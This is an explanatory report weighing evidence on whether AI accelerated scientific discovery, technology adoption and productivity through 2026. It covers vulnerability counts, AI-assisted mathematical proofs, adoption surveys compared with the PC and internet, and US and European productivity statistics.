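METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) plots 22 public series on software security, mathematics and algorithms. METR looked for a steeper slope in each and chose January 2026 as the date from which AI's effects might become visible. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

The sharpest change was in security. The table covers reports of vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in four sets of software. cURL transfers data and OpenSSL encrypts it. The last column scales the 2026 figure up to a full year and divides it by the 2025 total.

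| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 |

OpenSSL's factor is above ten, but its baseline is only six reports. The US National Vulnerability Database, which covers all kinds of software, matched its 2025 total by early August, for a factor of about 1.7. Stewart reports that Epoch AI's tracker shows a steep rise in serious vulnerabilities around late March, when Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview.

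These flaws were already in the software, so finding them faster makes it safer but isn't the same as inventing something. Part of the rise may also reflect how much people spent on looking for flaws. Many of the new finds are minor. Of the 15 cURL reports with signs of AI involvement, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the total number of reports rose by 45%, but the number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw, so that gap may shrink.

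METR thinks mathematics has probably accelerated too, but finds this harder to measure. Mathematicians posted 743 papers in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) to the preprint server arXiv in July 2026, about twice the monthly average for 2025. AI makes papers easier to write, so the increase could mean more text rather than more mathematics. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found in June that the number of papers in arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, while the other categories had sped up only slightly on average.

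Lists of famous problems avoid that difficulty but have few entries. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from the five lists METR checked. One was the Jacobian conjecture, from a list of 18 problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale drew up in 1998.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left a much longer list of problems. The Decoder reports that mathematicians had solved about 380 of the roughly 1,000 catalogued by September 2025, and that people and AI systems solved about 50 more in early 2026. METR's reconstruction shows the pace of solutions rising in 2024 and again in 2026, but METR can't explain the first rise, and the dates are unreliable. The problems also attracted more people. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes Wouter van Doorn, a customer support worker who nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics and is now the fourth most prolific commenter on the site that catalogues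 the problems.

Progress in algorithms did not clearly accelerate in any of seven series. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, with no recent change in pace. Gurobi, which solves planning problems such as scheduling, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its last four yearly releases. AI set the latest acknowledged record for training a small image-recognition model, but the improvement wasn't unusually large. AI's contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun were also a small share of the total. METR could count only published work, so companies may be making faster progress in private.

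### Disruptive papers and patents since 1945

METR's series mostly compare 2026 with the few years before it. Testing the claim of a compressed century requires a much longer baseline. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021) provides one, based on 25 million papers and 3.5 million American patents. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2023.

They used the CD index, which measures whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. The index looks at later papers that cite either the paper in question or the sources in its reference list:

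CD index = (later papers citing only this paper − later papers citing both) ÷ all of these later papers

Suppose ten later papers qualify. Six cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its sources, and two cite only the sources. The index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4. The index runs from −1, for work that consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that displaces it. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 after five years. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure, which also led to a Nobel prize, scores −0.22.

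Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruption score of papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The average for patents on computers and communications fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant, because the total number grew so much. This fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that research effort rose sharply while growth did not. If highly disruptive works are the right measure of progress, the pace was roughly steady for decades, and a tenfold speed-up would require ten times as many each year.

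The fall in the average may be partly due to errors in the data. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 if anyone cites it, because later papers can't cite sources that the database doesn't list. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, inspected 100 such papers and patents and found that most lacked references because of database errors. These entries became rarer over time, which pulled the average down. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that longer reference lists also lower the index, even if research hasn't changed. The lists have grown several times longer, so a later paper is now more likely to cite both a study and its sources.

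Park and colleagues had tried several corrections for longer reference lists, and the decline remained. In response to the first objection, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) reports that even the models Holst and colleagues designed to remove the bias show a statistically significant decline. It therefore looks more certain that disruptiveness fell than how much it fell. These studies can't yet settle what happened from 2017 to 2025, since the five-year index for a paper from 2025 won't be complete until 2030.

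### AlphaFold and the time it takes to make a drug

For those years, individual cases are more useful, and AlphaFold is the strongest. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and biologists used to work it out with X-rays or electron microscopes. Jedlička writes in *Quo Vadis?* (2026) that AlphaFold reduced months or years of this work to minutes. In 2022, researchers combined AlphaFold's predictions with experiments to find the structure of Pfs48/45, which leading laboratory methods had failed to determine. The malaria parasite needs this protein to develop inside a mosquito.

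That structure can show vaccine designers which parts of the protein to use. They still have to make the vaccine, test it on animals and people, and produce it in quantity. The effect of speeding up one step depends on how much of the total time it takes:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the step's share of the total time and s is the speed-up of that step. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop and finding a protein's structure takes one of them. Cutting that year to ten minutes makes the step more than 50,000 times faster, but the drug still takes nine years, so development as a whole is only 1.1 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require eliminating 90% of the total time, including most of the trials.

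The same thing happens in computing. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent announced in May 2025, made one important part of the software for training Gemini models 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%.

Newer systems work on more of the steps. Robin, a group of cooperating AI agents, reviewed hundreds of papers in about 30 minutes, a job its developers estimate would have taken people 294 hours. It then proposed two drugs for a form of age-related blindness, and they gave encouraging results in laboratory tests outside the body. The company Recursion used AI to help find a treatment for a rare disease that causes growths in the gut, and that treatment is in early and mid-stage trials. Both projects are advances, but neither has yet produced an approved drug.

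Most other AI discoveries of the period were in mathematics and computing. FunSearch, another Google DeepMind system, found new solutions to a problem about sets of points that avoid certain patterns. As late as April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom METR quotes, said that as far as he knew, language models hadn't made "a single new discovery". FunSearch is arguably a counterexample, but there were few others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries "remains short".

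### The autumn of 2026

In May an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026). On 8 September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster had posted results on related equations hours earlier. He was working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and building on a research programme started by two other mathematicians.

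In October, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. An example is finding a guest list that satisfies every one of a host's conditions, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays at home". With n possible guests, there are 2^n lists to try. Faster methods existed, but under the hypothesis their exponent could never fall below some fixed fraction of n. The new algorithms' exponents fall below any such fraction once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

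Computer scientists had used the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have now lost their basis. But the result has no practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store.

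OpenAI also reported that month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture. This 1991 conjecture is about how sharply waves can focus. It implies Stein's restriction conjecture, which, as Guth explains, implies the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture is that a set containing a line segment in every direction must have full dimension, even if its volume is zero. A count of discoveries could therefore record this proof as one or three.

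Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a simple estimate. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account, in which he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline of the main steps covers just under six weeks.

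### Converting proofs into years of progress

One could try to measure these results by how long each problem had been open.

| Problem | Posed | Solved | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May 2026 | 80 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | October 2026 | 27 |
| Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | October 2026 | 35 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 |

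That makes 309 years in six months, a speed-up factor of about 600. Like Herbst's total, this figure counts overlapping years more than once. The same method also gives a large speed-up for older proofs that didn't need modern AI. Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, after 357 years. Thomas Hales proved Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres in 1998, after 387 years, and Grigori Perelman finished proving the Poincaré conjecture in 2003, after 99 years. Together, that makes 843 years in nine years, a factor of more than 90.

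A problem's age doesn't show how much longer it would have stayed open without AI, so it can't be used to measure how much time AI saved. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that the time to prove a notable conjecture roughly follows an exponential distribution with a half-life of 100 years, though biases in the list of conjectures probably distort this. Under such a distribution, a conjecture that has been open for 167 years is as likely to be proved in the next decade as one posed yesterday.

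Forecasts are a better basis, because they estimate when the result would otherwise have come. In July 2025 the Metaculus forecast for a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis was April 2044, according to a list beside casens' question *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021). The proof came 17 years before that date. The forecast ranged from 2030 to 2075, so the gain could be anything from about 4 to 48 years. Just before the proof, the forecast was about 2035, which reduces the gain to eight or nine years. These forecasters expected some help from AI, so their dates are too early to show when the proof would have come without it. The gain for one theorem also doesn't measure the gain for mathematics as a whole.

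A fixed list of problems with a known past rate of solution comes closest to measuring the pace of a field. The mathematician Ben Green has kept a list of 100 open problems since 2018, and mathematicians solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. By mid-August 2026, people and AI systems had solved two more and half of a third. That is two to three times the earlier rate, but even at the earlier rate there would be about a one-in-nine chance of three or more solutions in that time. This method is unstable when solutions are rare. The Millennium list had one solution in its first 26 years and then two in less than eleven weeks, a rate about 260 times higher.

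Even a reliable count would not measure how useful a proof is to other mathematicians. Some readers of *Computational Complexity* complained that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem without advancing the science. One contrasted the solution with Perelman's proof, whose techniques found other uses. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the Riemann proof, in the form Alpöge released, as unreadable to humans. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify it greatly soon, and they may then learn much more from it.

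### Waiting for a computer or for an experiment

Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks he ran on the day of its release. The whole proof compiled by late afternoon, and one independent checker accepted it in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. People had to confirm that the statement in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, but experts had vetted it beforehand.

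An AI system that proposes a thousand mathematical proofs can discard the wrong ones almost at once, whereas a thousand proposed malaria vaccines would each need their own experiments, which take much longer. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that medicine or materials science will soon advance as fast.

Being able to check results quickly doesn't guarantee faster discovery either. Computers can score a chess program or time an algorithm automatically, yet METR's seven series on algorithms showed no clear acceleration. In January 2026, researchers reported that a simple model had improved on the best known results in all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. METR would have expected that technique to speed up progress on algorithms generally, and is somewhat puzzled that it hadn't by August.

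## Surveys and usage records of AI adoption

Discoveries and better models change society only when people use them. Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology through people, firms and countries. Three kinds of data track AI's diffusion, each with a different definition of "use". Most household surveys count anyone who reports using AI as a user, however rarely they use it. In business surveys, one manager answers for a whole company, often about the previous two weeks only. AI companies' records of accounts and messages show actual behaviour, but only on each company's own products.

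By the closest available comparison, AI has spread through American workplaces three to four times as fast as the personal computer did, but workers still use it for only a small part of their working time.

### Household surveys

Bick, Blandin and Deming designed a survey to compare AI with earlier technologies in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). In 1984, the US Census Bureau began asking workers whether they used a computer for their job. Bick and colleagues ask almost the same question about generative AI (AI that creates text, images, audio or video on request), and another about use outside work. They count anyone who answers yes to either question as a user.

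For each main wave in 2024, a survey company recruited just over 5,000 respondents aged 18 to 64 from an online panel. The panel isn't a random sample, so the economists weight the answers to match the population's education, occupations and other characteristics. People who join online panels may be keener on technology than most, but other surveys gave similar results. A second online panel found that 41% of adults used generative AI in late 2024, compared with 40% in the main survey. The share using ChatGPT, 29%, was also close to the 27% Pew found several months earlier in a sample drawn from postal addresses, which included people without internet access.

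By the second quarter of 2026, 62% of adults used generative AI (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, 2026). 45% of workers used it for their jobs (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 2026). The last two rows of the table come from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same survey.

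| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours spent using it | 4.1% | 6.3% |

These figures are approximate. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) later raised their estimate of adoption among adults in late 2024 from 39% to 45%, a correction larger than half a year's growth.

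Survey results also depend on the question asked. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that Gallup, polling in the same month, found that half of employees had used some kind of AI at work at least once during a year. Only 28% used it daily or weekly.

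Use also varies with education. In the European Union, 49% of people with a high level of education used generative AI in 2025, compared with 22% of those with a low level, according to *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026). In the United States, workers with a degree were about twice as likely as others to use it in 2024, and the same was true of computers in 1984.

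### Business surveys

The Census Bureau surveys American businesses about AI every two weeks. Each round goes to 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million, and each business answers every twelve weeks, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The Bureau originally asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*.

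In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 17%, almost entirely because the question had changed rather than because more businesses were using AI. An accountant who drafted letters with ChatGPT, for example, might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under the new wording, the rate had reached 24.6% by the two weeks ending on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

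Business use grew about 3.8-fold in three years, assuming the broader question would have raised the 2023 figure by the same proportion as it raised the 2025 figure. Joining the two series without adjusting for the change in the question gives 6.6-fold growth (24.6 ÷ 3.7).

Even the new question may miss a lot of AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares it with a European survey that lists eight AI technologies and asks about each. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Applying that ratio to the American production figure of 7% in early 2025 gives about 34% for any purpose, twice what the Bureau found when it broadened its question. A list probably reminds managers of uses, such as speech recognition in the phone system, that a general question doesn't bring to mind.

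Other measures of business use are much higher:

| Source | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | A business used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | A business in Ramp's payment records paid for AI that month | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | An executive reports that the firm uses AI (four countries) | 69% |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | A respondent reports regular use in at least one part of the organisation | Nearly 90% |

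In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) warns against treating such figures as a single series. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp result as covering more than half of all businesses, but the data come only from companies whose payments Ramp can see. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*.

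### Why workers report more AI use than businesses do

A Federal Reserve (2026) staff note compares three surveys from around the end of 2025. According to TechInformed's summary, 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used it for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it.

All three figures can be true at once, because most firms are small and most AI use is in large ones. In a hypothetical town with nine one-person businesses that don't use AI and one 91-employee company that does, only 10% of businesses use AI, but 91% of workers are at a business that does. If half of the company's employees use AI themselves, about 46% of the town's workers do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that weighting firms by their number of employees raised the Census Bureau's rate from 18% to 32%. By October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees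 reported using AI.

Managers may also not know that their staff use AI. A worker can open a free chatbot in a browser without asking anyone, and Bick and colleagues quote a software executive who saw employees start using online file storage the same way in the early 2010s. The St. Louis Fed article suggests that such hidden use explains little and that the gap came mostly from the narrow wording of the Bureau's old question.

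### AI companies' usage records

OpenAI has published the largest counts of users. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives a total of 1.2 billion for September 2026. The number of users grew about eightfold in roughly two years, then by about half in the next year. Percentage growth has to slow as a product runs out of new people to reach, but OpenAI still added about 400 million users in that last year. The totals may count people with two accounts twice and leave out anyone who uses only a rival product.

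*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, looking for information or writing. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study analysed 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts, when the service had 700 million weekly users.

Those users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That averages 25 messages a week for each weekly user, perhaps two or three short conversations. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier, but use for work could still have grown because the total was rising quickly. People at work most often wanted help with writing, which made up 40% of work messages, and about two thirds of writing requests were to edit or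 translate the user's own text, National Review notes. Only 4.2% of all messages concerned programming.

Anthropic's records look very different from ChatGPT's. In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 distinct work tasks, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations, and most of those ten involved coding. The difference reflects the two companies' customers more than AI use in general. The records also cover only what happens during conversations. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges that the company had lacked information on Claude's effects outside user sessions, and introduces a user survey to help fill that gap.

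### How long earlier technologies took to spread

The longest historical baseline comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It tracks how much each country used each technology over time, with measures such as the number of telephones.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) explains that these measures, plotted over time, follow curves of much the same shape in different countries. A curve's horizontal position shows the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. If one country's curve looks like another's moved 30 years to the right, the technology arrived there 30 years later. A lower curve means the country uses the technology less intensively.

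The average lag was 45 years. *How do new technologies diffuse* applies the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, including newer technologies, and finds an average lag of 41 years. Comin and Hobijn found that lags had become shorter for newer technologies. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that differences between countries in how much they used a technology shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

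AI's lag was five or six years, a seventh to a ninth of the historical average. The transformer dates from 2017, and people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release in November 2022. However, the average includes steamships and the telegraph, and adoption was speeding up long before AI, so this comparison makes AI look faster than a comparison with recent technologies would.

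Even after arrival in a country, the intensity of use in developing economies has averaged only 53% of the level in advanced ones. Claude's usage records suggest a similar inequality. After adjusting for population, the 20 countries that used Claude most accounted for 48% of its use in February 2026, up from 45% three months earlier, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*.

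### How much faster AI has spread than the PC and the internet

A fairer comparison would use recent technologies, a single country and matching survey questions. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) measures adoption from the first mass-market version of each technology: the IBM PC in August 1981, the commercial internet in April 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Generative AI reached about 40% of adults in two years, while the internet took about five years and PCs about twelve.

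At work, however, Bick and colleagues initially concluded that AI was spreading about as fast as the PC had. They estimated that 27% of workers used AI in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, compared with 25% who used computers three years after the IBM PC's release.

AI adoption has since outpaced computer adoption. *Access Denied* (Kominski and Newburger, 1999) reports that 24.6% of workers used a computer on the job in 1984, 36.8% in 1989 and 45.8% in 1993. If the share rose evenly between surveys, it reached 45.2% in mid-1993, about 12 years after the IBM PC was released. AI reached 45.2% in three and a half years, about 3.4 times as fast.

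| Comparison | AI | Earlier technology | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers using it, a little over three years after launch | 45% | PC: 25% | 1.8 |
| Time for use at work to grow from 33% to 45% | 21 months | PC: about 5 years | 3 |
| Time from launch to 45% of workers | 3.5 years | PC: about 12 years | 3.4 |
| Time from launch to about 40% of adults | 2 years | PC: about 12 years | 6 |
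| Time from launch to about 40% of adults | 2 years | Internet: about 5 years | 2.5 |
| Time from launch to about 60% of adults | 3.5 years | Internet: about 7 years | 2 |

Most of these factors depend on the choice of launch date, which Bick and colleagues made partly by asking ChatGPT. Counting personal computers from 1977, when popular home models such as the Apple II went on sale, would raise the factor of 3.4 to about 4.6. Counting AI from GPT-3 in 2020 would instead lower it to about 2. The second row, which gives a factor of 3, doesn't depend on launch dates because it measures only the time between two levels of use.

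The factor of 6 reflects cost as much as enthusiasm. To use a PC at home, a household first had to buy an expensive machine, and in 1984 only 8% of American households owned one. Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can try ChatGPT for free. AI therefore spread through equipment that people had spent decades buying for other reasons, and a count that starts in November 2022 leaves out those decades.

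None of these comparisons reaches a factor of ten. They also measure the spread of one technology, so they can't show that new technologies in general now spread this quickly.

### First use, hours of use and reorganised work

Workers can start using AI years before it changes much of their work. The 45% of workers who use AI for their jobs include people who ask it one question a month. Across all workers, people used AI for only 6.3% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, or about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues averaged an hour and a half a week, even though 69% of their firms used AI. The surveys of the 1980s have no matching figure for hours spent at a computer, so AI and the PC can't be compared on this measure.

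Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed nearly 14,000 workers for the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), asking which of the ten most important tasks in their occupations they did and which they used AI for. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But AI use reached a majority of workers in fewer than 3% of tasks, and no task exceeded 70%. If employers had redesigned jobs around AI, use should be close to 100% for some tasks. Instead, workers seem to be choosing their own uses, even within the same job.

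In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that adoption and diffusion set the pace of change, and they treat these as separate from inventing AI methods and building useful products. A new model can appear in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, decide who is responsible for mistakes, retrain its staff and change how they work together. A better model doesn't make those steps much shorter. Their main precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with a motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged whole factories around many small motors.

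Kapoor and Narayanan also object to the comparison with the PC because it ignores the price of a computer and the hours people spend using each technology. The figures on hours support the second point.

In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani restated the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now describe AI as transformative, expect rapid gains in capability and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that people and organisations, more than capability, will determine how soon the effects arrive. Because this version already expects rapid gains, it is harder to refute with a new benchmark record.

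Several findings fit their view. Common estimates of what AI can do predict that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use it, but only 17% do, probably because they handle private records. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that AI use in Europe and the United States is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, which suggests that learning takes time.

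The main reply is that AI avoids many of the delays that held up earlier technologies. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) attributes AI's rapid adoption partly to its running on existing equipment and being usable by typing or speaking, without special training. A factory owner had to buy electric motors and rebuild the floor, whereas a software update can give AI to every employee overnight. AI can also do some of the installation. A coding agent can connect a model to a company's old database, convert its files and write instructions for the staff, work that used to require scarce specialists.

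*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another response, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the essay's argument is correct.

The reply explains the speed of first use well but is weaker on the later stages, because an agent that can rewrite a hospital's software can't accept legal responsibility for a wrong dose or persuade two departments to merge. The available data on hours also show no sudden change. The share of work hours spent using AI grew by about half in 21 months, a rate at which it would double in just under three years. Over much of the same period, the length of the tasks AI could complete doubled about every four months.

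Bick and colleagues ask how long people spend using AI, but hours are becoming a poorer measure. Someone who spends ten minutes giving an agent a day's work might report only those ten minutes.

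## Productivity and employment statistics

Output is a better test of AI's effect than time spent using it. If AI raises output per hour of labour, the increase should eventually appear in government statistics.

Besides TFP, economists look at labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. A bakery that buys a second oven raises its labour productivity, but not necessarily its TFP, because TFP counts the oven as an input.

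### What decades of change would do to the figures

If normal progress means total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 1% a year, TFP would have to grow 2.5% a year to fit twenty years of progress into the eight years from 2017 to 2025. Fifty years of progress would require 6.4% a year, and a century about 13%.

Workers should also have moved between industries, as Americans did in the last century, from farms to factories and then to offices. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) finds that such moves contributed little to productivity growth in most rich countries in 2024. Most of the growth came from improvements within industries, although the industry categories are broad enough to hide some movement.

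### The American record

The table shows average yearly growth in American private business outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Period | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |

If growth in 2018 and 2019 was typical of the period that ended in 2019, total factor productivity in the United States rose by about 7% between 2017 and 2025. That is about the same as eight years of growth at the average rate since 1987, which is 0.9% a year.

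Total factor productivity (TFP) has grown 1.7 times as fast since 2019 as it did from 2007 to 2019, but more slowly than from 2000 to 2007. The timing doesn't clearly link the faster growth to AI either. As AI use spread, TFP growth slowed from 1.6% in 2023 to 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

There are no TFP figures for 2026 yet, only quarterly figures for labour productivity. Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The first estimate was 3.6%, which shows how unreliable a single quarter's figure can be. Productivity was up 2.4% from a year earlier.

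Output per hour worked in America has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. That is about 50% faster than in the previous business cycle, but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. In manufacturing, output per hour has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019, compared with 2.0% a year since 1987.

### The European record

Europe has access to much the same AI models as the United States but shows less sign of a speed-up in productivity. According to the OECD, output per hour grew by 1.1% a year in the European Union from 1995 to 2024 and by 1.8% in the United States. EU growth was 0.2% in 2024 and about 1.4% in 2025.

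Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026) reports that the euro area's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, was 1.3% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Hours worked rose by 0.5%, so output per hour grew by about 0.8%.

Ireland distorts these totals because foreign companies book large and erratic profits there. In *Q1 2026*, de Vries and McKeogh (2026) leave out the Irish industries that foreign multinationals dominate. By their figures, output per hour in the euro area rose only 2.0% between early 2019 and early 2026, or less than 0.3% a year.

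European total factor productivity (TFP) growth is no better. In the latest year of data, usually 2024, TFP reduced GDP growth in 14 of the 21 countries for which the OECD could calculate it. Across OECD members, median growth in output per hour fell from 2.0% a year in 2001–07 to 1.0% in 2008–19 and 0.8% in 2020–24.

The OECD suggests that the strong American figures may be an early, tentative sign of AI's effect, since AI adoption is high in the United States. It also lists other possible causes, including the shift to digital tools during the pandemic and the growth of trade in services.

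### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it productively, because building a data centre counts towards GDP even if the centre never has a customer. In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Rubinton and Patro (2026) describe the boom in AI investment as the way AI is already affecting GDP, while AI's effect on productivity remains in dispute.

Companies' spending on information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). But the United States imports much of this equipment, and GDP counts only domestic production. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annual growth rate in the first quarter, after net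 imports of computers and parts had subtracted 0.45 points.

Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The calculation excludes the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly local work.

Total factor productivity (TFP) helps to separate the effects of building AI infrastructure from the effects of using it, because statisticians count a finished data centre as capital. A country could therefore double its stock of AI chips and raise its GDP without raising TFP. TFP would rise if businesses used the chips to produce much more with the same resources.

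### Electric motors and the long wait

The low TFP figures could mean that AI hasn't yet changed much, or that its effects take time to show up. The electric motor, Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent, is the classic example of this. The economic historian Paul David analysed the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were asking why computers hadn't raised productivity.

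Electricity companies opened their first power stations in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from long shafts and belts, so owners had to place the machines near the shafts. Giving each machine its own motor let them arrange the work in a sensible order, put up cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But switching often required a new building, and the old factories still made money.

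Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and David linked roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors. The statistics since 2017 show no comparable jump.

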